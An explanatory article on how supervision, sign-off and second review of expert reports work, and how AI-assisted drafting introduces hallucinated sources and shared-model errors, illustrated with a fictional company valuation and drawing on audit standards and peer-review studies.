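# Professional Review of AI-Assisted Expert Reports: What It Catches and What It Misses

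## Expert reports, their reviewers and three kinds of error

In an expert report, a qualified person gives a professional opinion that others will rely on. Most of these people could not do the work themselves, and many had no part in choosing the author. An auditor says whether a company's accounts present its finances fairly, and shareholders who will never see the books buy or sell based on that opinion. A valuer puts a price on a business, and a bank lends against that price. A structural engineer decides whether a cracked car park can stay open, which matters to the owner, the insurer and anyone who parks there. A surgeon may explain to a judge whether another surgeon's operation fell below an acceptable standard. A government department may hire consultants to review a failing computer project, and ministers may continue or cancel it on their advice.

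Arbitrators, who settle commercial disputes privately in place of a judge, routinely depend on experts for technical, financial and scientific questions, and the quality of the experts' evidence often influences who wins, according to the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb) in its *Report on Party-Appointed Expert Witnesses in International Arbitration* (2026).

Readers who cannot check an expert's opinion need someone else to do it. In a typical firm, a supervisor reads the draft, a named professional accepts responsibility for it, and a reviewer from outside the team checks some reports before they are issued. These people have long experience with colleagues' mistakes and clients' wishes, but much less with work produced partly by an AI tool.

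These tools are mostly large language models (LLMs), AI systems that have learned from large amounts of text to write, summarise and reason in response to instructions. ChatGPT is the best known. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, lists six roles that an LLM can play for auditors: researcher, reasoner, writer, summariser, critic and orchestrator. The orchestrator role exists only in "agentic" systems, which pursue a goal over several steps without a person directing each one. The critic role matters most for review, because the critic may be examining another LLM's output.

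### A valuation with 200 checkable claims

A fictional case will help to keep the stages and the errors distinct. Two people each own half of a company called Ostrey Pumps. One wants to sell her half to the other, and her solicitor hires a valuation firm to value the whole company. The higher the valuation, the more she receives. Her co-owner will use the report to agree a price, and his bank will use it to decide how much to lend him.

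The finished report contains 200 checkable claims, which are statements that another competent person could find right or wrong, given time and the right documents. About 120 are facts and figures from the company's records, 40 are calculations, 25 are statements about the market based on outside sources, and 15 are assumptions and choices of method.

One short formula carries most of the weight:

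value = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

The discount rate is the yearly return that an investor would demand for the risk of owning the business. The growth rate is how fast the cash flow will rise each year, for ever. If Ostrey is expected to produce £1 million of cash next year, the discount rate is 12% and growth is 2%, the company is worth £1 million ÷ (0.12 − 0.02), or £10 million.

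### From instruction to issue

The work starts with a letter of instruction, in which the seller's solicitor sets the question and encloses documents. AI can be used even at this stage. The Law Society Gazette reported that one solicitor insisted on supplying an expert witness with an AI-generated draft report. Mr Justice Waksman, a High Court judge, called this "a gross breach of duty". When Bond Solon (2025), a company that trains expert witnesses, put the same situation to 525 of them, 71 said they would accept the instruction.

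Next the valuer collects data such as accounts, contracts and market figures. An LLM can search for sources and condense long documents, and most of the AI users in Bond Solon's survey had used it at this stage. Some had it summarise long statements or build a chronology. One used ChatGPT only to extract tables from PDF files, and warned that the output needs detailed checking because the tool tends to summarise without being asked. This is a problem in a valuation because a row missing from a revenue table is hard to notice.

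The next stage is analysis, in which the valuer chooses a method, settles the assumptions and runs the numbers. Experts told Bond Solon that they had used AI to calculate results, check spreadsheets and write code for handling large volumes of data. One used it as a "debating board" to challenge their own opinions, but not for any of the writing. Keeping AI out of the writing reduces the risk of invented text, but using a model to challenge the discount rate may affect the final figure more than using one to tidy the valuer's sentences.

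When people talk about AI-assisted reports, they usually have drafting in mind. Some experts in the survey used AI to turn bullet points into prose, and others had it draft whole paragraphs. James McCreath, a barrister whom RICS (the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors) quotes, told experts they were free to get a first draft of complex factual material from AI, so long as they did not treat it as a substitute for checking the detail. The practice has already come up at trial, in a case CBS News reported in *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*.

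The draft then goes to a supervisor, usually a more senior valuer, who reads it and sends back questions. A named professional then signs off, accepting responsibility for the report before the firm issues it. Some reports also get a second review. In audit, the formal version is the engagement quality review, in which someone outside the audit team evaluates the team's significant judgements before the report goes out. At any of these points, the reader can paste the draft into an LLM and ask what is wrong with it. The author may well have done so already, since several of Bond Solon's respondents used AI to proofread their reports and one listed "checking academic references" among their uses of AI.

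The same model may write a passage and then check it, since nothing in the process ensures that the author and reviewer use different models. A firm that buys one AI tool for all its staff gives both of them the same tool. The overlap can also occur within a single product, as the FRC notes that many agentic systems have one LLM playing several roles in turn, in response to different prompts.

The last reader is the user, the bank's credit officer, who has forty pages to read and may ask an LLM for a summary. That would put one more model between the valuer's opinion and the decision to lend.

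### How many experts use AI

Of the 525 expert witnesses who answered Bond Solon's survey in September 2025, 106 (20%) said they had used AI in that role, up from 9.31% a year before. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, an interim report from the body that advises on civil justice in England and Wales, repeats the 20% figure.

*Groundbreaking research finds 31,000 expert witnesses working in UK* (Hilborne, 2026) reports an estimate that about 31,000 people in the UK do expert witness work, 7,500 of them regularly. The survey reached fewer than one in fifty of the 31,000. Seven in ten respondents worked in medicine or healthcare, and only 11 gave accountancy or finance as their specialism, so the survey provides almost no evidence about people who value companies. The question about AI use was also imprecise. Some respondents counted an ordinary Google search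 as AI use, while others who search the same way may have answered no. The survey did not cover auditors and consultants who never appear in court.

The number is also more than a year old, and the current figure is probably higher. Secretariat (2026), a consultancy, surveyed the legal industry with ACEDS, an association for specialists in electronic evidence, and published the results in July 2026. About 17% of firms were using AI with expert witnesses and another 45% were evaluating it, while 91% of respondents had used generative AI for some purpose in the past year. These percentages describe law firms and other organisations, so they can't update Bond Solon's count of individual experts, but they also suggest that use has risen.

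Experts' own attitudes may slow the adoption of AI a little. Early in 2026 the Expert Witness Institute (EWI) surveyed its members, and most of the 184 who replied were open to technology that helps them find and organise information but resisted anything that touches their professional judgement. The two are hard to separate, because a tool that chooses which documents an expert reads also influences what the expert thinks. The Civil Justice Council has now recommended that experts declare their use of AI to the courts (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court*, 2026), and such declarations may provide better counts of that use.

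### Three kinds of error

Three working terms, which are not established professional vocabulary, help classify possible errors in the Ostrey valuation. They group errors by where they came from and how they escaped detection, which matters more for review than how large the errors are.

Client-driven error arises because the party who benefits from the conclusion pays the author, or because the author wants to please that party. In the Ostrey report, the valuer's own evidence supports growth of 2% a year. The seller's solicitor suggests that 4% might be more realistic, and the valuer, who wants more work from the solicitor, writes 4%. The value becomes £1 million ÷ 0.08, or £12.5 million, and the seller's half rises by £1.25 million.

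The Law Society Gazette noted of Bond Solon's 2024 survey that solicitors pressing experts to "improve" an opinion is among the issues that come up every year. In 2025, 27 of the 525 respondents chose pressure to change a report as their most common complaint about solicitors, while 188 chose late payment. Each person could pick only one complaint, so the 27 don't show how many experts have ever felt such pressure. Reviewers can predict the direction of client-driven error. If they know who is paying and what that client wants, they know which of the 15 assumptions to check first.

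Tool-driven error originates in software or an AI model, regardless of the author's intent. The Ostrey report supports its 12% discount rate by citing a study of returns in the pump industry, with a title, year and page number, but the study does not exist. The valuer asked an LLM for a source and the LLM invented one. Such invented content, which appears in a model's output as fact, is called a hallucination. The Civil Justice Council explains that lawyers have encountered the same problem in citations to cases that look real but are not.

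Because the study was invented, the 12% discount rate has no support, although it could still be right. With growth at 2%, a discount rate of 13% would make the company worth £9.1 million, and 11% would make it worth £11.1 million. The error could therefore help or hurt the seller, so a reviewer will not find it by asking who benefits.

Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, may also keep the reviewer from questioning the rate. A senior valuer who knows the industry might expect a rate nearer 14% but accept 12% because the tool supplied a precise-looking footnote.

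The FRC identifies five faults in the output of LLMs: hallucinations, omissions, distortions of meaning or emphasis, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. Unlike an invented source, an omission leaves nothing on the page for a reviewer to look up.

Errors in AI-assisted work can begin with the person using the tool. The FRC treats misuse of a sound output as a separate risk from a deficient output, and a valuer who misreads an accurate AI summary has made an ordinary human mistake. The FRC also describes an auditor who uploads last year's memo as background for an AI tool. Parts of the memo are out of date, so the tool's answer is wrong too. On a strict reading, that error began with the auditor and the tool passed it on.

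Shared-model failure is a tool-driven error that goes unnoticed because the people who should catch it rely on the same model or on one that makes the same errors. Ostrey makes one pump design, under licence from another manufacturer. The licence ends in six years, and Ostrey has no right to renew it. Both facts are in the report, but the formula assumes that cash flows will continue forever. That assumption is usual for an established, profitable company but wrong here. The valuer's AI proposed the method. When the reviewer asked an AI whether the method was appropriate, it answered that the method was standard.

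With only six years of cash to count, the calculation changes to:

value = £1 million ÷ (0.12 − 0.02) × [1 − (1.02 ÷ 1.12)⁶]

That comes to about £4.3 million, if 12% is the right discount rate after all and the business is worth nothing once the licence ends. A strong current model might well notice this mismatch, which is obvious so that the mechanism is easy to see. Real cases would depend on subtler points.

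According to the Civil Justice Council, tools that run on LLMs reflect the errors and biases in the text they learned from, and these may be harder to identify than hallucinations. Searching a library catalogue exposes an invented study, but not a model's tendency to default to the textbook method. Two models that learned from the same textbooks may both have this tendency, even if different companies made them.

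The terms can overlap. The invented study would become a shared-model failure if the reviewer asked an AI to confirm the reference and the AI did so. The inflated growth rate stays client-driven even if the valuer has an LLM write persuasive paragraphs defending it, because the error began with the valuer's wish to please the client. However, those paragraphs may make the error much harder to spot.

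The same report can contain all three errors. Even if its other 197 claims are correct, including all the arithmetic, it will still value a company worth about £4.3 million at £12.5 million.

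## How supervision, sign-off and second review work

Before the Ostrey valuation goes out, the supervisor, the person who signs it and the outside reviewer are each likely to check some of its 200 claims closely and accept the rest. Professional rules influence which claims they check. Auditors have unusually detailed rules for this, so audit is the best field for seeing how the process works.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that auditors in many countries follow, usually in a version issued by their national regulator. Its ISA 220 (Revised) covers the audit team and the engagement partner, who leads the team and is responsible for its report. Its ISQM 2 covers the engagement quality review. Both apply to audits of accounting periods that began on or after 15 December 2022. Neither applies to a private valuation like the one of Ostrey Pumps,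 but we can still use the Ostrey report to see what such rules would catch.

### What the engagement partner must do

The UK edition, the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 220* (2021), requires the partner to be involved throughout the audit, closely enough to know whether the team's significant judgements and conclusions are appropriate. Significant judgements include how large an error in the accounts must be before it matters, which auditors call materiality, and whether the company can stay in business. A partner who only signs at the end has broken the rules, even if the accounts are correct. The FRC's warning signs of too little involvement include reviewing the audit plan late and leaving no evidence of supervision.

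The partner can delegate much of the work. The IAASB staff guide *ISA 220 (Revised), Quality Management for an Audit of Financial Statements* (2022) explains which parts. Where the standard requires the partner to "take responsibility for" something, another suitable member of the team may do it. The partner must meet the other requirements personally, though colleagues may supply information. So a manager may read a trainee's work, but the partner must decide whether the managers have read enough of it, and early enough.

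The standard divides this oversight into direction, supervision and review. Direction means telling people what their task is and why it matters. Supervision means following their progress, coaching them, and moving a task to someone more experienced if it is harder than expected. Review means having a more experienced colleague consider whether the evidence is sufficient and supports the conclusion. Firms can decide whether that colleague reads every working paper (the auditors' record of what they did and found) or only a selection.

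How closely supervisors and reviewers read the work depends on its risk and complexity and on who did it. If the person who audited a company's computer system last year does so again, and the system has barely changed, the FRC accepts lighter supervision and a less detailed review. Less experienced staff may need fuller instructions and more frequent contact, sometimes face to face. They should be able to question senior colleagues, including the partner, while the work is going on, and to raise concerns without fear of reprisal. A supervisor therefore learns about the work partly from the file and partly from knowing the staff and talking to them.

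The partner has to read fewer papers, only those on significant matters and significant judgements, including anything contentious, plus whatever else the partner considers relevant. The partner must also read the accounts, the audit report and formal letters to the company's management, its board or a regulator before they go out, but "need not review all audit documentation". If the valuation firm followed the same rules, its partner would read the reasoning behind the discount rate, the growth rate and the choice of formula, and then the finished report, but could leave the 120 figures from the company's records to others.

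When a team uses technology that the firm has approved, the partner may be able to rely on the firm's own programmes for developing and maintaining it. However, the FRC lists automation bias among the unconscious biases that can weaken an auditor's scepticism, and a firm may require specialists to evaluate a tool's output. The IAASB also removed older wording that entitled teams to rely on their firm's quality systems, because it did not want them to do so "blindly". Teams may now ordinarily depend on the firm's procedures unless their own experience, or information from elsewhere, suggests that the procedures are not working. This is an improvement, but teams can still rely on a faulty procedure until someone notices the problem.

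Before dating the report, the partner must be satisfied, from reading and discussion, that the team has enough good evidence for its opinion. The team must also have met its ethical duties, including independence from the client. Any disagreement within the team or with the second reviewer must be resolved, and any required second review must be complete. Finally, the partner must "stand back", in the IAASB staff's words, and decide whether they were involved enough to justify relying on the team's judgements. If they weren't, the partner can't sign yet and may have to change the audit plan or review more of the work. A partner can complete this step honestly and still miss a wrong figure in the file that only a trainee has read.

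The partner remains accountable for the whole audit, including the parts that other people did. In the UK, the partner signs the report in their own name. The FRC can fine partners or stop them from signing audits, and a client that loses money because of a careless audit may sue the firm.

### What the second reviewer examines

Many audits never get a second review. The FRC's *International Standard on Quality Management (UK) 1* (2021) requires firms to arrange one for audits of listed companies, for other work where the law demands it, and wherever the firm decides that the risk calls for it.

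The reviewer may be another partner, someone else at the firm or an outsider, but can't be a member of the audit team. The FRC's *International Standard on Quality Management (UK) 2* (2021) also requires the reviewer to have the competence, time and authority for the job. A former engagement partner must wait at least two years before reviewing audits of the same client. *Engagement quality review for smaller practices*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, points out that two partners can no longer swap the roles of engagement partner and reviewer every year, so a small firm may run out of candidates.

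The Irish edition, *International Standard on Quality Management (Ireland) 2* (2023), issued by the Irish audit regulator IAASA, explains why a former engagement partner must wait before becoming the reviewer. The same judgements often recur each year, so the former partner would be reviewing their own earlier decisions. IAASA also warns about reviewers who report to the engagement partner, whose pay the partner sets, or who face a partner with an aggressive or dominant personality. These sensible concerns are all about relationships between people. Nothing in the eligibility rules prevents the reviewer from using the same software as the team.

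The reviewer first reads what the team says about the client and what the firm knows about weaknesses in its own work, then discusses the significant judgements with the partner. Next, the reviewer selects documents about those judgements and considers what the team based each judgement on, whether the documents support the conclusion, and whether the conclusion is appropriate. The reviewer also reads the accounts and the draft report, and considers whether the team consulted others on difficult questions and whether the partner was involved enough.

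Reviewers can look beyond the judgements the team chooses to show them. IAASA says that a reviewer may notice other areas where the team should have made a significant judgement, and ask about them. This is probably the best chance of catching the licence problem at Ostrey. A reviewer who knows the pump industry might see that the text doesn't discuss how long the business will last, and ask why. The reviewer needs that knowledge to think of the question, because nothing in the text looks wrong.

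The FRC says that the review is not meant to establish whether the whole audit complies with professional standards, and that the reviewer does not have to obtain any evidence. Suppose the Ostrey reviewer questions the 12% discount rate, and the valuer produces a memo that supports the conclusion and cites the invented study. If the reviewer asked for a copy of the study, the valuer would discover that it does not exist. But the rules do not require the reviewer to ask, so a review that followed all of them could still miss the invented study.

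Reviewers who object tell the partner first, and if the answer doesn't satisfy them, they tell the firm that they can't complete the review. The partner can't date the report until the review is complete. Frequent conversations between the reviewer and the team help settle problems early, but IAASA warns that they can lead the reviewer to make the team's decisions, which leaves nobody independent to evaluate them.

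The reviewer must leave a record that an experienced outsider could follow. IAASA doubts that a signature or completed checklist alone demonstrates a robust appraisal, and suggests that reviewers consider what other conclusions the team might have reached. The reviewer's name goes into the audit file, and a regulator may discipline a reviewer who did the job badly. The engagement partner remains responsible for the audit itself.

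### Lawyers, engineers and journal reviewers

The American Bar Association publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which US states adapt for their own lawyers. Rule 5.1 covers the supervision of other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers help from people who are not lawyers, including outside services. Both require "reasonable efforts" to ensure that the work meets professional standards, but neither specifies how much the supervisor must read. A supervising lawyer typically sees the draft and perhaps the most important cases, and trusts the junior to have read the others and quoted them correctly. Supervisors answer for a junior's misconduct if they ordered or knowingly approved it, or if they learned of it in time to limit the harm and did nothing. A lawyer who signs a document for a US federal court takes a more direct risk. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signature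 certifies that the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law, and a judge can impose penalties if the lawyer did not.

Engineers in the United States work under a stricter standard called responsible charge. State licensing laws generally allow engineers to put their seal on a design only if they had direct control of the work and supervised it personally. The engineer therefore sees the drawings and calculations as they develop, not just at the end, but still trusts site measurements, manufacturers' test results and the software that computes the loads. Engineers can lose their licences over a bad design. After two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of the engineer who had sealed the drawings and of the project engineer who worked under him. A steel fabricator had changed the way the walkways hung from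 the ceiling, and the engineers had approved the change without calculating how it would affect the connections.

Peer reviewers for scientific journals have the least information to work from. They read a manuscript, usually without the laboratory notes and often without the raw data, and trust that the authors did what they describe. They advise an editor, who decides whether to publish. Most are unpaid, many journals never tell authors who reviewed their work, and reviewers seldom face consequences for missing an error. Peer review is still worth studying because journals have run some of the clearest experiments on how many errors a qualified reader finds.

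### How many planted errors reviewers find

To test peer review, researchers have put known mistakes into a paper and counted how many the reviewers reported. Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, took a paper that a medical journal had already accepted and added eight weaknesses. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses.

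The trial mainly tested whether anonymity made a difference. Some reviewers knew who had written the paper and others did not, and the researchers asked some to sign their reports and others not to. One group didn't know it was taking part in a study. The groups found an average of 1.7 to 2.1 weaknesses, and the differences were small enough to be chance. The two groups that had to sign averaged 1.7 and 1.8, so signing produced no visible improvement. But signing a journal review risks little more than embarrassment, so the result may not hold when a signature could end a career.

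Ten years later, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, reported a larger trial at the BMJ, a general medical journal. They randomly assigned 607 reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training, and sent them all the same three papers in turn. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. Before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. They averaged 2.71 on the second paper and 3.0 on the third, but those papers contained different errors, so the rise doesn't prove that the reviewers got better. Schroter and colleagues concluded that short training had only a slight effect.

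Reviewers differed widely in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on the failings of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors around the first average of 2.58, so some reviewers found almost none and others found five or more. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper.

Some errors were also much easier to find than others. Reviewers most often reported biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial sorts its patients into groups. More than 60% of reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Finding the flaw may have persuaded reviewers to reject the paper, or those who already disliked the paper may have looked harder. Reviewers did worse on errors about the context of a study, which they could recognise only if they knew the surrounding research.

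*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and also found that training, mentoring and feedback had no effect on the quality of reviewers' reports. The trials' results were inconsistent and many participants dropped out, so a modest benefit is still possible. The unpaid reviewers in the BMJ trial spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper with training and about 109 without it, but still did not report most of the major errors.

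These figures don't transfer directly to audit or valuation. A journal usually sends a paper to more than one reviewer, who together should find more errors than any one of them alone. An audit supervisor has the working papers, can talk to the staff and may spend days on the file. On the other hand, the planted errors were flaws of method that a trained reader could recognise on the page. An invented figure that is consistent with the figures around it would be harder to find, however long the reviewer spent reading.

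### What inspectors find in finished audits

Audit has no error rate as clear as the BMJ's, but regulators do inspect the files of completed audits. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, reported serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and about 39% in 2024. In these cases, the inspectors decided that the firm had issued its opinion without enough good evidence.

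The rates overstate how often audits in general fail, because the PCAOB selects many of the riskier ones. A deficiency means that the auditor hadn't done enough to know whether the company's accounts were right, not that they were wrong. But PCAOB standards require a second review for every public company audit, so each deficient audit should have passed through supervision, a partner's sign-off and a reviewer from outside the team before an inspector found the gap. The figures don't show how many problems these checks had already caught and corrected, so they can't show what proportion review catches.

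When the IAASB was drafting ISQM 2, South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA (2019), wrote that its inspections often found second reviewers who were not objective enough. The IAASB's *ISQM 2 Basis for Conclusions* records concern among audit oversight bodies that the reviews were not robust enough. The waiting period and the warnings about dominant partners respond to these complaints. They should make reviewers more willing to challenge a colleague, but reviewers still need to know which claims to challenge.

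### Whether signing makes partners more careful

Sign-off rests on the idea that people take more care when their name is on the result. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, tested this in the UK, where a new rule required audit partners to sign reports in their own names. They used several indirect measures of audit quality to compare the first year under the rule with earlier practice.

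Abnormal accruals fell significantly after the rule came in. A company's profit depends partly on estimates, such as how much of the money customers owe will be paid. Abnormal accruals are the part of these estimates that a statistical model can't explain, and researchers treat large ones as a sign that managers may have made the results look better than they were. Companies also became less likely to meet an earnings threshold, and meeting one can be another sign of manipulation. Auditors issued more qualified reports, in which they state a reservation about the accounts, and charged higher fees.

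The higher fees may mean that partners did more work. *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report*, by the law firm Cooley, quotes Carcello and Li, who argue that accountability may lead partners and their teams to carry out more procedures and cite earlier research in which it increased auditors' effort. Partners may also have charged more for the added personal risk. The rule came in around the time of the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious. But Carcello and Li also compared the UK companies with similar ones in the United States and elsewhere in Europe, and the results still generally favoured the signature requirement.

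A similar rule in the Netherlands seems to have changed very little. In *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) compared Dutch audits before and after the rule. They also compared the Netherlands with the UK, which hadn't adopted signatures at the same time. They found no substantial change on several measures, and their tests suggested they would have detected an effect large enough to matter economically.

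The United States chose a milder version. *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) explains that Rule 3211 requires audit firms to name the partner who led the audit in a separate public filing called Form AP. Supporters expected partners to feel more accountable and investors to learn their track records. Opponents replied that partners already faced internal checks and outside oversight, so naming them would add little.

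*What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested the US rule by comparing the change at companies it covered with the change at companies it didn't. This cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a good year for the economy. One comparison group was companies that published their reports before 31 January and so did not have to file the form, according to Virginia Tech's *Sarah Stein's Research Casts Doubt on Value of PCAOB Regulation*. Cunningham and colleagues found that any immediate effect appeared only for particular measures, comparison groups or types of company, and cautioned that their evidence was early.

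Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, reached a different conclusion about the same rule. They found higher audit quality, higher fees and shorter delays before the audit report in the rule's first year. Results can depend on the choice of comparison group, which may help explain the disagreement. Together, the four studies provide some support for a personal signature in the UK, none for one in the Netherlands, and inconclusive evidence on naming partners in the United States.

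Most of these measures also reflect client-driven error more than accuracy. Abnormal accruals, earnings thresholds and qualified reports all indicate something about whether an auditor stood up to a company's managers, but none of them measures mistakes in the auditor's own files. A team could misquote a dozen contracts in its working papers and still do well on all three, so even the encouraging UK result is little evidence that a signature helps partners find factual errors.

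### Why reviewers concentrate on judgements

When time is limited, it makes sense to check first the claims that can change the answer most. If a trainee at the valuation firm copies one invoice wrongly and overstates Ostrey's cash flow by £10,000, the valuation rises by £10,000 ÷ 0.10, or £100,000, which is 1% of £10 million. The growth rate that the seller's solicitor suggested raises the valuation by 25%, so an hour checking that rate is probably more useful than an hour checking invoices. But some plain facts from the company's records also have a large effect. The expiry date of Ostrey's licence, for example, removes more than half of the value.

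Reopening every source and repeating every calculation would also be expensive, because the reviewer would redo much of the job and the client would pay for it twice. So reviewers read the 15 assumptions and choices of method closely and check a sample of the other 185 claims.

A reviewer who checks only a sample of claims will often miss isolated errors. If one of the 185 claims is wrong and the reviewer picks 20 at random, the chance of picking the wrong claim is 20 ÷ 185, or about 11%. If five are wrong, the chance of picking at least one rises to about 44%, but the reviewer will probably still miss most of them.

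Sampling works much better when the person who made the errors can explain them. Suppose a trainee at the valuation firm took all five wrong figures from last year's accounts by mistake. The supervisor finds one of them and asks her where it came from. She opens the file, sees the wrong year on the cover, and knows which four other figures she took from it. The supervisor's sample therefore only needs to be large enough to have a fair chance of catching one of the five errors.

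The conversation can also bring out problems that the sample missed. The trainee may admit that she never found the signed version of a contract, or hesitate when asked how she chose the comparable companies. Her initials are on the working paper, so she has a reason to be careful, and a supervisor who has seen her earlier work knows how much to check. It is therefore reasonable for the supervisor to take routine facts on trust from a trainee who has opened the documents and can answer questions about them.

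If the trainee asked an LLM for the facts and pasted in its answers, she can tell the supervisor which tool she used and perhaps what she typed. She can't explain why one source is real and the next is invented, because she didn't open either. The supervisor could ask the model, but its explanation may be plausible and have little to do with how the claim got into the report. Finding one invented source is still a good reason to check everything else the model supplied, but the supervisor can do that only if somebody recorded which claims came from the model.

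## Why professional standards concentrate on client pressure

Auditing rules for choosing a second reviewer deal with relationships between people, not software. Although some other professions' standards do cover tools, their emphasis is similar. Two of the clearest examples of this emphasis are the accountants' ethics code and the English rules for expert witnesses, which are both based on the concern that experts will want to please whoever hired them.

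### Five threats to an accountant's judgement

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of ethics that accountancy bodies in many countries adopt or adapt. The code covers all of an accountant's professional work, so it would apply to the Ostrey valuation if the valuer is an accountant. It adds stricter independence rules for audits.

Accountants must look for anything that threatens their basic duties, such as objectivity, competence and integrity. They then ask whether a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that they were still meeting those duties. If not, they must remove the cause, apply a safeguard, or give up the work. Their professional code sorts the threats into five types.

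| Threat | What it means | How it could arise at Ostrey | A typical safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways the accountant's judgement | The seller's solicitor provides a third of the valuation firm's income | Reduce the firm's dependence on one client and refuse fees that rise with the result |
| Self-review | The accountant relies on earlier work, their own or a colleague's, without evaluating it properly | The firm wrote Ostrey's cash flow forecast last year and now values the company from it | Have someone outside the team review the work |
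| Advocacy | The accountant promotes the client's position so far that objectivity suffers | The valuer also negotiates the sale for the seller | Give the two jobs to separate teams |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the accountant too sympathetic or too trusting | The valuer and the seller are old friends | Give the job to another valuer |
| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the accountant from being objective | The solicitor threatens to hire another firm unless the growth rate goes up to 4% | Ask another firm to redo part of the work |

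For audits, the code sets numerical limits for some of these safeguards. If a listed company provides more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for two years running, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the audit before the firm issues its opinion. After five such years, the firm must normally resign. A partner can lead a listed company's audit for up to seven years and must then stay off it for five. The code also makes it harder for a client to quietly replace a stubborn auditor by requiring the incoming auditor to ask the outgoing one for any information that might be a reason to refuse the job.

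The self-review threat comes closest to the problem of an AI model checking its own work. However, its definition refers to earlier judgements by the accountant or another person in the same firm, and the usual safeguard is to have a different person do the review. If an outside reviewer checked the Ostrey formula with the valuer's own AI tool, the firm would still have applied the safeguard correctly.

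### The expert's duty to the court

English courts address the same worry by changing whom the expert works for. The best-known statement of the expert's duties comes from *The Ikarian Reefer*, a 1993 judgment in an insurance dispute over whether a ship's owners had destroyed it deliberately. Mr Justice Cresswell thought that some of the expert witnesses had lengthened the trial by misunderstanding their role, so he set out what they should have done.

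Experts should form their opinions independently, without letting the needs of the litigation influence what they write. They should keep to their own field and never argue the client's case. They should state the facts and assumptions behind an opinion, disclose facts that count against it, and say when they don't have enough data. If they change their minds after the two sides have exchanged reports, they should promptly tell the other side.

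Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, in force since 1999, gives experts a duty to help the court that overrides any obligation to the people who instruct or pay them. In their reports, experts must give the substance of their instructions, so the judge can see what the solicitor asked for, and must state that they understand this duty and have complied with it. The other side can send them written questions. The court can tell opposing experts to meet and list what they agree and disagree about, or order both sides to share one expert. Guidance from the Civil Justice Council forbids fees that depend on the outcome of the case.

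Some of these rules could also expose an error caused by an AI tool. Experts must give details of the literature they relied on, so if the price of Ostrey ended up in court, the buyer's lawyers could look for the pump industry study and discover that it doesn't exist. Experts must also say who carried out any test or measurement they used, what that person's qualifications are, and whether the expert supervised the work. These requirements make sense only if a person did the work. The valuer could sincerely sign the statement about duty to the court, because a valuer who trusts an invented footnote isn't trying to help the client.

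### How far a client can shift an opinion

There is good evidence that clients influence experts even without asking for anything. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same case files. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Each expert met a lawyer who supposedly represented that side, then scored the offenders with two standard risk-assessment tools.

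The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The gap was larger on a psychopathy checklist, which requires judgements about matters such as remorse, than on a tool that mostly counts facts such as age and past convictions. The widest gap was about 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the hiring side had no influence.

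In real cases, lawyers can also look for an expert who already agrees with them. Murrie and colleagues ruled this out by assigning experts to sides at random, so the experts' beliefs about who was paying them must have caused the difference. The result comes from forensic psychology, but the contrast between the two tools probably holds in other fields. This contrast supports reviewers' habit of concentrating on judgements, at least when they are looking for client-driven error.

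*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes a similar tendency in auditors. In one experiment, 139 professional auditors assessed several ambiguous accounting cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were on average 30% more likely to find its accounting acceptable than those who imagined working for someone else. The auditors had no real client to lose, so the effect may be larger in practice.

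Property appraisals provide evidence from ordinary work. In the United States, a mortgage lender usually has an appraiser value a home after the buyer and seller agree on a price. If the appraisal is below that price, the lender may offer a smaller loan and the sale may collapse, which almost nobody involved wants. *Information Losses in Home Purchase Appraisals* (Calem, Lambie-Hanson and Nakamura, 2015) found that about 30% of appraisals exactly matched the contract price and fewer than 10% were below it. If appraisers made independent estimates that were right on average, roughly half should be below the contract price.

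Appraisers could produce this clustering without giving in to pressure, because the price a buyer has agreed to pay is good evidence of what a home is worth and a sensible appraiser would consider it. But Calem and colleagues also found that appraisals matched the price more often when a slightly lower value would have pushed the borrower into a more expensive band of mortgage insurance. The borrower's insurance costs are not evidence of what the home is worth, so that pattern is hard to explain without some wish to help the deal go through.

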